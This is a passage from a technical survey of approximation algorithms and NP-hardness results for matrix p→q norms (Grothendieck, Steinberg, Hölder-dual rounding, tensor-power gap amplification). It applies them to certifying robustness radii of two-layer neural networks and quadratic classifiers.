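Grothendieck's inequality implies that CP(A) is at most K_G·‖A‖p→q for all p ≥ 2 ≥ q. Bhattiprolu and colleagues credit this observation to Krivine and, independently, Nesterov. If the vectors ui and vj form an optimal solution, CP(A) is the relaxed sum for the matrix with entries ‖ui‖·Aij·‖vj‖, evaluated at the unit vectors in their directions. By Grothendieck's inequality, replacing these unit vectors with some choice of signs σi and τj gives a sum of at least CP(A)/K_G. The numbers yi = σi‖ui‖ and xj = τj‖vj‖ then satisfy the original constraints, because the constraints involve only the lengths, and they give ⟨y, Ax⟩ ≥ CP(A)/K_G.

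For every r ≥ 2, the programme certifies at least 56% of the radius that the formal constant of a two-layer network would certify. But the argument for this bound keeps the lengths from the relaxed solution and rounds only the directions to signs, and it still gives a factor of 1.78 near p = q = 2, where the programme is exact.

### Steinberg's bound

Steinberg proved a bound in 2005 that does approach 1 as p and q approach 2. It uses the numbers γt, where γt is the t-th root of the average of |g|^t for a standard Gaussian g. These increase with t, from γ1 = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 through γ2 = 1 to γ4 = 3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32, and they grow without limit. The approximation factor is at most

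min(γp/γq, γq*/γp*).

Steinberg worked with the dual of a slightly different relaxation, but a short argument proves the same bound for CP(A). Let wj = Σᵢ Aij·ui at the optimum. Each optimal vj points in the direction of wj, and the value of the programme is the ℓp* norm of the vector of lengths ‖wj‖.

Draw a standard Gaussian vector g and set yi = ⟨g, ui⟩. Entry j of Aᵀy is then ⟨g, wj⟩, a Gaussian with standard deviation ‖wj‖. The average of the p*-th power of ‖Aᵀy‖p* is therefore (γp*·CP(A))^p*. In the same way, the average of the q*-th power of ‖y‖q* is at most γq*^q*, because the ui satisfy the programme's constraint. Since ‖Aᵀy‖p* never exceeds ‖A‖p→q·‖y‖q*, comparing the averages gives

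γp*·CP(A) ≤ γq*·‖A‖p→q.

The comparison holds because p* ≤ 2 ≤ q* and a power mean never decreases as its exponent increases. The same argument applied to the transpose of A gives the other term in the minimum.

This is close to the Kwapień–Maurey theorem. The number γq* bounds how much longer the Gaussian vector y can be than its Euclidean counterpart, as type 2 does, and 1/γp* bounds how much shorter Aᵀy can be, as cotype 2 does. Bhattiprolu and colleagues give γp as the type-2 constant of ℓp for p ≥ 2, and the larger of 2^(1/q − 1/2) and 1/γq as the cotype-2 constant of ℓq for q ≤ 2. Steinberg's bound has the same weakness as the theorem, since both terms are infinite for the ∞→1 norm.

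### Hölder-dual rounding

Bhattiprolu and colleagues looked for a rounding that works near both ends of the region. They started from the observation that random hyperplane rounding is a best response. Given the Gaussian numbers ⟨g, ui⟩, the vector y in the cube that has the largest inner product with them is the vector of their signs. For a different ball the best response is different. In the ℓq* ball, it is proportional to

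sign of ⟨g, ui⟩ times |⟨g, ui⟩|^(q−1),

which is the vector for which Hölder's inequality holds with equality. For q = 1 the exponent is 0 and only the sign remains. For q = 4/3 each number becomes its cube root, and for q = 2 the numbers stay as they are. The xj use the exponent p* − 1 in the same way.

The analysis follows Krivine's, with another function in place of the arcsine. If two unit vectors have inner product ρ, the average product of their rounded values, before scaling to the unit balls, is γq^q·γp*^p* times

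f(ρ) = ρ + (2 − q)(2 − p*)/6·ρ³ + …

Bhattiprolu and colleagues identify f as ρ times a hypergeometric function, a type of power series. For q = p* = 1, the cubic coefficient is 1/6 and f is the arcsine. For p = 4 and q = 4/3, the coefficient is 2/27, less than half as large. If p or q equals 2, every term after the first vanishes, so f(ρ) = ρ and the average is already proportional to the inner product.

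In the other cases they cancel f by transforming the vectors before rounding, as in Krivine's proof. Apart from the Gaussian constants above, every term then shrinks by the same factor c. To find c, take the power series of the inverse of f and make all its coefficients positive. Then c is the point where the new series equals 1, which for the arcsine is Krivine's ln(1 + √2). Scaling the rounded vectors to the unit balls costs at most γq^(q−1)·γp*^(p*−1), which leaves an approximation factor of

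1/(c·γp*·γq).

The inverse of f has no simple formula for general p and q, and its coefficients do not change steadily with the exponents. Most of the paper is a complex-analytic proof that c is never below ln(1 + √2)/1.00863. Hence for all p ≥ 2 ≥ q the programme's approximation factor is at most

1.00863/(ln(1 + √2)·γp*·γq) ≈ 1.144/(γp*·γq).

They believe the constant 1.00863 is an artefact of the proof. By duality, the same expression bounds Φ(ℓp, ℓq), and it is always smaller than Pisier's bound.

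Take p = 4 and q = 4/3, so that p* is also 4/3. Since γ4/3 ≈ 0.870, the factor is 1.144/0.870² ≈ 1.51. Steinberg's bound for this pair is larger only in the third decimal place. The improvement is greater at p = 8 and q = 8/7, where the new bound gives 1.66, compared with 2.16 from Steinberg and 1.78 from Grothendieck's inequality. For pairs with q = p*, Bhattiprolu and colleagues found an improvement from p = 4 up to p = 66, beyond which Krivine's constant is better. This year's bound of 1.7799 on K_G lowers that upper limit to about 58.

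The rounding also appears to do better for some pairs than the uniform constant 1.144 implies. For p = 4 and q = 4/3, the theorem guarantees only that c is at least 0.874, but the first few terms of the series suggest that it is about 0.93. The factor for this pair would then be about 1.42, though the truncated series doesn't prove this.

### Hardness inside the region

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the p→q norm within a factor below 1/(γp*·γq) for any p ≥ 2 ≥ q. *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) proves this by extending the labelling argument of Briët and colleagues. If we measure the matrix's output in ℓq instead of ℓ1, the nearly Gaussian sums in that argument give γq instead of γ1. Approximating the 2→q norm within a factor below 1/γq is therefore NP-hard. By duality, approximating the p→2 norm within a factor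 below 1/γp* is also NP-hard.

The proof of the general case multiplies two such matrices, one mapping ℓp to ℓ2 and the other ℓ2 to ℓq. If both norms are small, the norm of the combined map is at most their product, γp*·γq. But if both are large, the combined norm could still be small, because the first matrix may send the vector it stretches most to one that the second hardly stretches. Extra structure in the matrices from the reduction ensures that some vector is stretched a lot at both steps.

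For p = 4 and q = 4/3, the hardness threshold is 1/0.757 ≈ 1.32, and the proven factor is 1.51. When p or q equals 2, the threshold equals the factor that Steinberg's bound guarantees, so there is no gap. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (Ghosh, 2025) still gives the same general expressions for the threshold and the proven factor, so the gap between them does not seem to have narrowed since 2018.

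In the ∞→1 case, the matrices in the labelling argument are positive semidefinite. The relaxation already achieves a factor of π/2 for such matrices, so no hardness proof that produces them can go beyond π/2. Bhattiprolu, Lee and Tulsiani (2022), in *Separating the NP-Hardness of the Grothendieck Problem from the Little-Grothendieck Problem*, changed the construction so that the matrix is no longer positive semidefinite, and proved NP-hardness for a factor of π/2 + ε0, where ε0 is a fixed positive constant. The threshold for ℓ∞ certificates is therefore at least π/2 + ε0, even without the Unique Games Conjecture.

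### The constants for two-layer networks

For a network, set p = ∞ and q = r* and apply the programme to [A, Ae]. Steinberg's bound becomes γr/γ1, and the Hölder-dual bound becomes 1.144/(γ1·γr*). The table evaluates both, together with K_G ≤ 1.7799, and keeps the smallest:

| Perturbation exponent r | Proven factor | Best bound | NP-hard below | Share of the radius guaranteed | Most that any efficient method could guarantee, if P ≠ NP |
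|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.253 | Steinberg | 1.253 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 1.465 | Steinberg | 1.386 | 68.3% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 1.648 | Hölder-dual | 1.440 | 60.7% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 1.729 | Hölder-dual | 1.511 | 57.8% | 66.2% |
| ∞ | 1.780 | K_G | 1.571 | 56.2% | 63.7% |

The shares are fractions of the radius that the formal constant would certify. At r = 4, Steinberg's bound is 1.649, so the two methods give nearly the same bound there. The Hölder-dual bound is the best from r = 4 to about r = 29, above which K_G is smaller.

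On the network with two hidden units from the earlier sections, the formal constant is 2 for every r. The programme returns 2 for r = 2, about 2.105 for r = 4 and 2.414 for r = ∞. It therefore overestimates the constant by 0%, 5% and 21%, well below the worst cases in the table.

### Is cotype really what decides it?

Between ℓp spaces, a constant factor is achievable if the domain's dual and the target both have bounded cotype-2 constants, but this condition is not necessary. For example, when r = 1, the gradient is measured in ℓ∞, whose cotype-2 constant is √m for m inputs, and any factorization of the identity map on ℓ∞ through Euclidean space loses a factor of √m. The formal constant is still easy to compute exactly, without Euclidean geometry, because an algorithm can check the m coordinates of the gradient one at a time.

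Bhattiprolu and colleagues therefore set aside the cases p = 1 and q = ∞. They report that, among the other pairs, those known to have dimension-free factorizations are exactly those with known constant-factor algorithms. They ask whether the two properties coincide for more general norms, and whether the approximation factor measures a distance from Euclidean space. They describe their results as only modest evidence for this.

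For r strictly between 1 and 2, there is no short list of coordinates to check, and the cotype-2 constant of ℓr* grows like m^(1/r − 1/2). At r = 1.5 this is m^(1/6), or about 3 for 784 inputs and 7 for 150,528. Although this growth is slow, it means that factorization no longer guarantees a constant factor. It does not settle whether some other efficient method could keep the factor constant.

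## For which pairs of norms is a constant factor ruled out or unknown?

If r is strictly between 1 and 2, the dual exponent r* is above 2, and the formal constant of a two-layer network is half of an ∞→r* norm. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010), in *Approximating Matrix p-norms*, proved that approximating this norm within any constant factor is NP-hard. The [A, −A] construction extends this result to the formal constant. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed share, even 1%, of the radius that the formal constant would certify, for networks of every size.

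They ruled out larger factors by assuming that some problems in NP need more than quasi-polynomial time, meaning time of the form 2^((log n)^c) for a constant c. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0. This almost polynomial factor eventually exceeds every constant and every power of log n, but stays below every fixed power of n. The assumption is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, such as the one OpenAI announced, would not refute it.

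These hard cases lie between the tractable cases r = 1, where the formal constant is exact, and r = 2, where the semidefinite relaxation guarantees 79.8% of the radius. When r is near 1, the hardness appears only in very large networks. For any vector v with m entries, ‖v‖r* is between ‖v‖∞ and m^(1/r*)·‖v‖∞. Multiplying the exact constant for r = 1 by m^(1/r*) therefore gives a sound bound that is too high by at most that factor. For r = 1.05 and 784 inputs the factor is only 1.37, but for any fixed r above 1 it grows without limit as m increases.

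### Small gaps and tensor products

A direct reduction from Max-Cut gives hardness for factors slightly above 1. Given a graph, the reduction builds a matrix with one column per vertex and one row per edge. Each row has +1 at one end of its edge, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere. If x is a vector of signs, the row for edge ij gives xi − xj, which is ±2 if the edge crosses the cut and 0 if it does not. The ∞→r* norm of the matrix is therefore 2 times the r*-th root of the size of the largest cut. Approximating the largest cut within a ratio better than 16/17 is NP-hard, so approximating the norm within a factor below (17/16)^(1/r*) is also NP-hard. For r* = 3 this factor is about 1.02.

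The same argument works for r* = 1 and r* = 2, where constant-factor algorithms exist. Exponents above 2 differ in that a proof can make the gap arbitrarily large.

The usual tool for amplifying the gap is the tensor product A⊗A, whose entries are all the products of two entries of A. It acts on a square table of numbers by applying A to every column and then to every row. If the norm of A⊗A is always the square of the norm of A, then A⊗A squares the gap, and the tensor product of k copies of A raises it to the k-th power.

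But norms do not always multiply in this way. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has an ∞→1 norm of 2. Its tensor product with itself sends (1, 1, 1, −1) to (2, 2, 2, −2), so its norm is at least 8, more than the 4 that multiplying would give. If the norms of the matrices on the small side of the gap grow like this, the gap can close.

The multiplication rule, ‖A⊗A‖ = ‖A‖², holds for p→p norms. A⊗A acts on a table of numbers by applying A to every column and then to every row. Each step multiplies the sum of the p-th powers of the entries by at most ‖A‖^p, so the norm of A⊗A is at most ‖A‖². The table with entries xi·xj, where x is the vector that A stretches most, attains this bound. Bhattiprolu and colleagues used a convexity argument to extend the rule to every pair with p ≤ q. The extension doesn't cover the ∞→r* norm, which has p > q, so a proof has to amplify the gap for a different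 norm and then convert the result.

### From a small gap to any constant

Bhattiprolu and colleagues built a modular proof of this kind in 2018. With r between 1 and 2, it passes through these norms:

| Norm | Operation that leads to it | NP-hard factor |
|---|---|---|
| r*→2 | reduction from the labelling problem | below 1/γr |
| r*→r* | multiply by a random Gaussian matrix | below 1/γr |
| r*→r* | take tensor powers | any constant |
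| r→r | transpose | any constant |
| r→1 | multiply by a random r-stable matrix | any constant |
| ∞→r* | transpose | any constant |

The starting gap comes from the labelling argument in the previous sections, which shows that it is NP-hard to approximate the r*→2 norm within a factor below 1/γr. For r = 1.5 this threshold is about 1.106. It falls to 1 as r approaches 2, as it must, because the 2→2 norm is the largest singular value, which can be computed efficiently.

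The next step replaces the Euclidean norm of the output with the ℓr* norm. Let B be a matrix with N rows and n columns of independent standard Gaussian entries. If z has Euclidean length 1, the entries of Bz are independent standard Gaussians, so ‖Bz‖r* is close to γr*·N^(1/r*). The proof requires this for all unit vectors z at once, and a concentration theorem of Schechtman bounds the largest deviation by a multiple of √n. This deviation is negligible relative to N^(1/r*) once N grows faster than n^(r*/2). The ℓr* norm of Bz is then nearly a fixed multiple of the Euclidean norm of z for every z. The r*→r* norm of BA is therefore nearly proportional to the r*→2 norm of A, so the gap carries over to the r*→r* norm.

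Now the two exponents are equal, so tensor powers amplify the gap. For r = 1.5, seven copies turn a factor of 1.106 into 2, and 23 copies turn it into 10. Any constant factor needs a constant number of copies, so the matrix stays polynomial in size. An almost polynomial factor requires the number of copies to grow like a power of log n. The matrix then has quasi-polynomial size, which is why the result needs the stronger assumption.

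The proof transposes the matrix, which turns the r*→r* norm into the r→r norm, and then uses r-stable random numbers to replace ℓr in the target with ℓ1. If Z1, …, Zn are independent copies of an r-stable number Z, then a1·Z1 + … + an·Zn has the same distribution as ‖a‖r·Z. Gaussians have this property for r = 2. For r between 1 and 2, r-stable numbers take very large values more often than Gaussians do, but their mean absolute value is finite, so the mean absolute value of the sum is ‖a‖r times a constant. If a matrix S has many independent rows of these numbers, averaging over the rows makes ‖Sa‖1 nearly proportional to ‖a‖r for every a. A few huge entries could distort the average, so Bhattiprolu and colleagues set any row that contains one to zero. On the order of n³ rows are then enough.

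Multiplying by S converts the r→r norm into the r→1 norm, and a final transposition gives the ∞→r* norm. Bhattiprolu and colleagues state their theorem for finite exponents, but the construction of S also works with ℓ1 as the target, the case needed for networks.

Because B and S are random, this proof shows only that a constant-factor algorithm would give randomized polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan's proof avoids randomness by amplifying a Max-Cut gap for the r*→r* norm. In that norm the entries of x need not be signs, so they introduce a reference entry x0 and add the terms

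|x0 + xi|^r* + |x0 − xi|^r*

for every vertex i. For r* > 2, the ratio of these terms to |x0|^r* + |xi|^r* is largest when |xi| = |x0|. With r* = 3, it is 4 when |xi| = |x0| and 2 when xi = 0. With r* = 2, the ratio is 2 for every xi, by the parallelogram law, so the extra terms cannot force the entries to have equal size.

When the graph has a large cut, a vector of signs then gives a large value. This makes it easy to pass to the ∞→r* norm. A vector x with N entries satisfies ‖x‖r* ≤ N^(1/r*)·‖x‖∞, with equality for sign vectors. Replacing the ℓr* ball with a cube therefore multiplies the norm by at most N^(1/r*), and by exactly that much if a sign vector attains the original norm, so the gap between the large and small norms does not shrink. The actual construction gives the entries unequal weights, but the argument is the same.

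### What the growth of the cotype constant adds

The r-stable matrix S embeds ℓr in ℓ1 with little distortion, but this step works only for r ≤ 2. Any space that embeds in ℓ1 with little distortion has a cotype-2 constant of at most about √2, while the cotype-2 constant of ℓr grows with the dimension when r > 2, so no such S exists in that range. For r > 2, however, Nesterov's programme does achieve a constant factor.

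In the hard case, r < 2, the cotype-2 constant of ℓr* grows with the dimension, which limits how accurate certificates that factor the matrix through Euclidean space can be. For example, if a network has m hidden units that each take a different input with weight 1, then A is the identity matrix. The ∞→r* norm of A is m^(1/r*), but by a random-sign argument like the one for the identity map on ℓ1 in the previous section, every certificate ‖G‖·‖F‖ from a factorization A = GF is at least √m.

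Any such certificate is thus too high by a factor of at least m^(1/2−1/r*), the rate at which the cotype-2 constant of ℓr* grows. The norm of an identity matrix is easy to compute directly, so the unbounded cotype-2 constant proves only that Euclidean factorization fails. The claim that every efficient method fails depends on the reductions from labelling problems or Max-Cut.

### Norms with p less than q

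Norms with p < q are called hypercontractive. Two-layer networks with one output never lead to such norms, but maps with several outputs can. In the earlier image reconstruction example, this happens if we measure the error in the sensor readings in ℓ2 and the error in the image in ℓ4.

The proof has fewer steps if both exponents are above 2. The Gaussian matrix B turns a gap for the p→2 norm into a gap for the p→q norm, and tensor powers amplify the new gap directly because p < q. Duality then covers pairs with both exponents below 2. This was the first NP-hardness result for approximating any norm with p < q. If q is an even integer, Bhattiprolu and colleagues can remove the randomness by replacing B with an explicit matrix of signs.

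We can now sort all pairs by the position of 2:

| Exponents | What an efficient algorithm can achieve |
|---|---|
| p = 1, q = ∞, or p = q = 2 | the exact value |
| p ≥ 2 ≥ q | a constant factor |
| 2 < p and 2 < q < ∞, or 1 < p < 2 and q < 2 | no constant factor, unless NP has efficient randomized algorithms |
| p ≤ 2 ≤ q, apart from the exact cases | unknown |

The unknown region includes pairs such as 1.5→3, but most research concerns its edge, the 2→q norms with 2 < q < ∞.

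### The 2→q norm

The method above cannot start at p = 2, because the 2→2 norm has no gap to amplify. A direct reduction from the labelling problem is also difficult when q > 2. It gives each vertex of the graph a block of coordinates, and a good labelling corresponds to a vector spread evenly over the blocks. An ℓq norm with q < 2 favours such vectors, but one with q > 2 favours vectors concentrated on a few blocks, which can have a large norm while containing no information about the labels of most vertices.

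According to Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, Barak and colleagues proved in 2012 that approximating the 2→4 norm is NP-hard, but only for factors of the form 1 + 1/n^c, which approach 1 as the matrix grows. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also ruled out polynomial-time algorithms for much larger factors, up to about 2^√(log n). If OpenAI's claimed refutation of the hypothesis is correct, the second result no longer rules out those factors.

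Barak and colleagues also gave two algorithms. One distinguishes matrices whose 2→q norm is at most c times their smallest nonzero singular value from those whose norm is at least C times that value, for constants c < C. It takes time exponential in about n^(2/q), or √n for q = 4. The other approximates the fourth power of the 2→4 norm in quasi-polynomial time, with an error of at most a chosen fraction of ‖A‖2→2²·‖A‖2→∞². This product is an easy upper bound on the fourth power, so the algorithm gives little information when the true value is much smaller than the product.

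The 2→4 norm is linked to the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis because vectors concentrated on few coordinates have a large 4-norm relative to their 2-norm. Define both norms using averages over a graph's vertices. Suppose that a set S contains a fraction δ of the vertices, and let f be 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. The averages of f² and f⁴ are both δ, so the ratio of the 4-norm of f to its 2-norm is δ^(1/4)/δ^(1/2) = δ^(−1/4). This ratio is 10 if S contains one in every 10,000 vertices, while it is 1 for a vector whose entries are all ±1. If few edges leave S, then f lies close to the space spanned by the eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix with large eigenvalues, so the projection onto that space has a large 2→4 norm. Barak and colleagues also proved a converse, so a good enough approximation of such norms could be used to tell whether the graph has a small set with few outgoing edges.

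Hopkins and Tiegel conclude that, under standard complexity assumptions, a sufficiently fast constant-factor algorithm would refute the hypothesis. Bhattiprolu and colleagues point out that any proof of the hypothesis must also prove that the 2→q norm is hard to approximate. The claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would not settle this, and *Graph Partitioning with Demands* (2026) does not treat it as established, because the Lean verification of the claimed proof contains a placeholder where a proof should be.

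The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite relaxations. Harrow, Natarajan and Wu showed, without relying on any unproved assumption, that it needs nearly log d rounds to approximate the 2→4 norm of a matrix with d columns within a constant factor. A fixed number of rounds therefore cannot achieve a constant factor for all d, although a different kind of algorithm might.

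Recent hardness results come close to the 2→q norm. *Inapproximability of Finding Sparse Vectors in Codes, Subspaces, and Lattices* (2024) proves that finding the vector with the fewest nonzero entries in a subspace is NP-hard within any constant factor, under randomized reductions. Bhattiprolu (2026), in *Inapproximability of ℓ1→ℓ2 Subspace Distortion*, replaced the count of nonzero entries with a smoother measure of concentration,

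√n·‖x‖2/‖x‖1,

which is 1 for a vector of signs and √n for a vector with a single nonzero entry. He proved that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the largest value of this ratio over a subspace within an almost polynomial factor, unless NP has randomized quasi-polynomial algorithms. His reduction checks whether a vector is close to a vector of signs by taking random samples of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to n coordinates. Tests that read only a few coordinates, the standard tool in this field, tend to miss a concentrated vector.

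The result does not carry over to operator norms. By duality, the 2→q norm is a q*→2 norm with q* < 2, where x ranges over the whole space, but Bhattiprolu's problem restricts x to a subspace. This restriction can make the problem much harder. The 1→2 norm of a matrix is easy to compute because it is the length of the longest column, but the restricted problem with the same two norms is extremely hard. In November 2026, Bhattiprolu still thought that proving hardness for p→2 norms with p < 2 would require further ideas.

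Algorithms have improved in the meantime. For a matrix with rows x1, …, xm, the fourth power of ‖Xv‖4 is the sum of ⟨xi, v⟩⁴, which equals

⟨v⊗v, T(v⊗v)⟩, where T = Σ (xi⊗xi)(xi⊗xi)ᵀ.

The fourth root of the largest eigenvalue of T is therefore an upper bound on the 2→4 norm, too high by at most a factor of d^(1/4).

Guth, Maldague and Urschel (2023), in *Estimating the Matrix p→q Norm*, found a better method that tries only m + 1 vectors, the top right singular vector and the m rows. Let w be the unit vector that the matrix stretches most. If w has a small inner product with every row, no entry of the output is large, and the largest singular value gives a good estimate. If w has a large inner product with some row, that row is a good test vector. For the 2→4 norm, the estimate is within a factor of 2^(1/3)·m^(1/12). Hopkins and Tiegel note that preprocessing can reduce the number of rows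 to about d², which makes the factor of order d^(1/6). Their own algorithm achieves d^(1/8) in polynomial time. Under an earlier trade-off between accuracy and running time, the same factor took time of about 2^√d.

For d = 784, the three factors are 5.3, 3.0 and 2.3, ignoring constants. Hopkins and Tiegel show that d^(1/8) is the best factor their approach can achieve, but nobody has ruled out that, for every ε > 0, some polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of d^ε.

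### What efficient methods can still guarantee

For a two-layer network with r between 1 and 2, the simplest fallback is the ℓ2 relaxation. The ℓr* norm of the gradient never exceeds its ℓ2 norm, so the relaxation gives a sound bound. The ℓ2 norm can exceed the ℓr* norm by a factor of m^(1/2−1/r*), and the relaxation adds its own loss, so the bound is at most

√(π/2)·m^(1/2−1/r*)

times the formal constant. For r = 1.5 and 784 inputs this is about 3.8.

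We can do better by also using the exact constant for r = 1. For any vector v, the sum of the |vj|^r* is at most ‖v‖∞^(r*−2)·‖v‖2². Let L1 be the formal constant for ℓ1 perturbations and U2 the relaxation's bound for ℓ2 perturbations. Then

U = U2^(2/r*)·L1^(1−2/r*)

is a sound bound for ℓr perturbations. L1 is at most the formal constant for r, and the previous paragraph limits how far U2 can exceed it. Combining these facts gives an approximation factor of (π/2)^(1/r*)·m^((r*−2)/r*²), which Guth and colleagues attribute to Steinberg.

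| r | r* | ℓ2 relaxation alone, m = 784 | Combined bound, m = 784 | Combined bound, m = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 19.1 | 1.71 | 2.53 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 9.25 | 2.44 | 4.58 |
| 1.33 | 4 | 6.63 | 2.58 | 4.97 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.81 | 2.44 | 4.37 |
| 1.75 | 2.33 | 2.02 | 1.82 | 2.52 |

The exponent of m is at most 1/8, reached at r* = 4, so doubling the worst-case loss takes at least 256 times as many inputs. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the combined bound guarantees about 20% of the radius that the formal constant would certify, for every r between 1 and 2. The hardness results show that this share must fall towards zero as networks grow, but they don't show that it is small at the sizes people use.

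On the network with two hidden units from the earlier sections, L1 and U2 are both 2, so the combined bound gives the exact constant for every r from 1 to 2. It is also exact on the identity matrix, where Euclidean factorization fails. The bound is loose only when some of a network's gradients are large in a single coordinate and others are spread over many. For example, suppose 784 hidden units are each connected to a different input, 783 of them with weight 1 and one with weight 784^(1/3) ≈ 9.2. For r = 1.5, the formal constant is 11.6 and the combined bound is 20.0, which is 72% too high.

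For arbitrary p and q, Steinberg proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm can achieve a factor of order n^(25/128), where n is the larger dimension of the matrix. Guth and colleagues lowered the exponent from 25/128 (about 0.195) to 3 − 2√2 (about 0.172). The worst pair for their method is p = √2 and q = 2 + √2, which lies in the unknown region. For this pair, the factor is at most 3.4 for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns and 11.1 for those with a million. Their guarantee becomes weak as p approaches ∞, so it doesn't improve the bounds in the table.

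The test vectors also have a practical drawback for certification, because they give a lower bound on the norm and a certificate requires an upper bound. To get an upper bound, we have to multiply the estimate by the guaranteed factor. If the estimate was nearly exact, the resulting bound is too large by almost that whole factor. Guth and colleagues reduce this excess with a version of the factor that depends on the matrix and can be smaller.

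### Matrices without negative entries

The hardness results for p ≥ q depend on A having negative entries. If every entry of A is non-negative, Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan showed that an iteration Boyd proposed in 1974 computes ‖A‖p→q to any desired precision whenever p ≥ q, including pairs on the same side of 2. The iteration starts from a positive vector x, computes Ax, raises each entry to the power q − 1, multiplies by Aᵀ, raises each entry to the power 1/(p − 1), and rescales the result to have ℓp norm 1. For p = q = 2 this is the power method.

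The iteration works when all the entries of A are positive and p ≥ q, because the ratio ‖Ax‖q/‖x‖p then has only one critical point among positive vectors and the iteration cannot get stuck at a local maximum. It also gives an upper bound at every step. If M is the largest factor by which the step multiplies any entry of x before rescaling, then ‖A‖p→q^q ≤ M^(p−1). Stopping early therefore still gives a sound certificate, whereas the length reached by the ordinary power method when stopped early does not. If some entries of A are zero, we can replace them with small positive numbers, which can only raise the norm. For p < q there may be several local maxima, and Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan relate the problem to finding the densest part of a graph, which is also difficult.

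For two-layer networks, p = ∞ and no iteration is necessary. Suppose that, for each input, multiplying its weight into each hidden unit by that unit's output weight gives products that all have the same sign. Each row of A then has entries of one sign, so setting all the slopes to 1 maximizes the size of every coordinate of the gradient at once. For every r, the formal constant is therefore ‖Ae‖r*, where e is the vector of n ones. Classifiers rarely satisfy this condition, because their output weights are differences between the weights for two classes and usually have both signs. Replacing each entry of A with its absolute value gives a sound bound for any network, but it ignores cancellation between hidden units. For the network with two hidden units and r = 1.5, this bound is 2.52, while the exact value is 2.

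## What happens for quadratic classifiers and for norms outside the ℓp family?

A quadratic classifier computes the score

f(x) = ⟨x, Ax⟩ + ⟨b, x⟩ + c

and outputs its sign as the class. A is a symmetric matrix, so the score can depend on products of two inputs. In this section n is the number of inputs, since there are no hidden units. The gradient 2Ax + b grows without limit as x grows, so f has no finite Lipschitz constant unless A is zero. A certificate has to bound the drop in the score directly.

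Suppose that f(x) is positive. A perturbation δ lowers the score by

f(x) − f(x + δ) = ⟨δ, Mδ⟩ + ⟨v, δ⟩, with M = −A and v = −(2Ax + b).

The prediction is safe at radius ε if the largest drop in f over ‖δ‖r ≤ ε is less than f(x). For ℓ∞ perturbations, the extra sign τ that turned the formal constant into an operator norm also lets us make the linear term quadratic. Replacing ⟨v, δ⟩ by τ⟨v, δ⟩, with τ between −1 and 1, leaves the maximum unchanged, so certification means maximizing a quadratic form in (δ, τ) over a box. This form is usually indefinite, meaning it is positive for some vectors and negative for others.

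For f(x) = 1 + x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 at the input x = 0, a perturbation δ lowers f by −(δ1δ2 + δ1δ3 + δ2δ3). The largest drop over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is ε², because two of any three signs must agree. The true radius is therefore 1. The semidefinite relaxation replaces δ1, δ2 and δ3 with vectors of length at most ε. Its optimum is 1.5ε², reached by three vectors in a plane at angles of 120°, whose pairwise inner products are −ε²/2. This stays below 1 only up to ε ≈ 0.816. The relaxation overestimates the drop by a factor of 1.5, so it underestimates the radius by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22.

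### Why the factor grows with n for ℓ∞ perturbations

For the ∞→1 norm, the same kind of relaxation is within K_G of the true value in every dimension. Applying Grothendieck's sine-series proof to a quadratic form shows what goes wrong. The coefficients of the series alternate in sign. A term with a positive coefficient contributes at most that coefficient times the largest value of the form, but a term with a negative coefficient can contribute as much as its size times the most negative value. Adding up the coefficients gives

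relaxed optimum ≤ 1.651·(maximum) + 0.651·|minimum|,

with both extremes taken over the cube.

In the bilinear problem, reversing the signs of x alone turns the maximum into the minimum, so the two have the same absolute value and the total is 2.301 times the maximum. In a quadratic form, both factors change sign together, so the minimum can be much larger than the maximum in absolute value. For example, the form −Σ δiδj over all pairs i ≠ j, with n even, has maximum n and minimum −n(n − 1), so with 784 inputs the minimum is 783 times as large in absolute value.

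The growing factor is specific to the one-sided maximum. *Symmetric Grothendieck Inequality* (Friedland and Lim, 2020) proves that the relaxation for the largest absolute value of a quadratic form is within a factor of sinh(π/2) ≈ 2.301 in every dimension. A bound on the absolute value is also sound for certification, but it counts perturbations that make the classifier more confident. In the example with 784 inputs, this bound would be at least 783 times the largest drop.

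A different rounding gives a bound that involves only the maximum. Let u1, …, un be the optimal vectors of the relaxation, each of length at most 1, and set xi = ⟨g, ui⟩ for a standard Gaussian vector g. The average of xi·xj is exactly ⟨ui, uj⟩, so the average of the form at x equals the relaxed optimum. But x can leave the cube. The form at x is at most ‖x‖∞² times its maximum over the cube, so

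relaxed optimum ≤ E‖x‖∞²·(maximum).

Each xi is a Gaussian with variance at most 1, and the largest of the n squares xi² has mean at most 2·ln n + 2. The factor is therefore at most 15.3 for 784 inputs and 25.8 for 150,528.

The logarithm comes from the type-2 constant of ℓ∞, which grows like √log n. This constant appears because the average of ‖x‖∞² measures how large a random sum can get in the ℓ∞ norm. The bilinear problem depends only on the cotype-2 constant of the dual space ℓ1, which is √2.

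A better analysis of the relaxation cannot remove the logarithm, because Alon, Makarychev and colleagues found quadratic forms in 2006 for which the relaxed optimum exceeds the maximum by a factor of order log n. Arora and colleagues showed in 2005 that, for some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of (log n)^c unless every problem in NP can be solved in quasi-polynomial time. This rules out every constant factor, but an algorithm with a factor between (log n)^c and log n remains possible.

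### Certifying and learning quadratic classifiers

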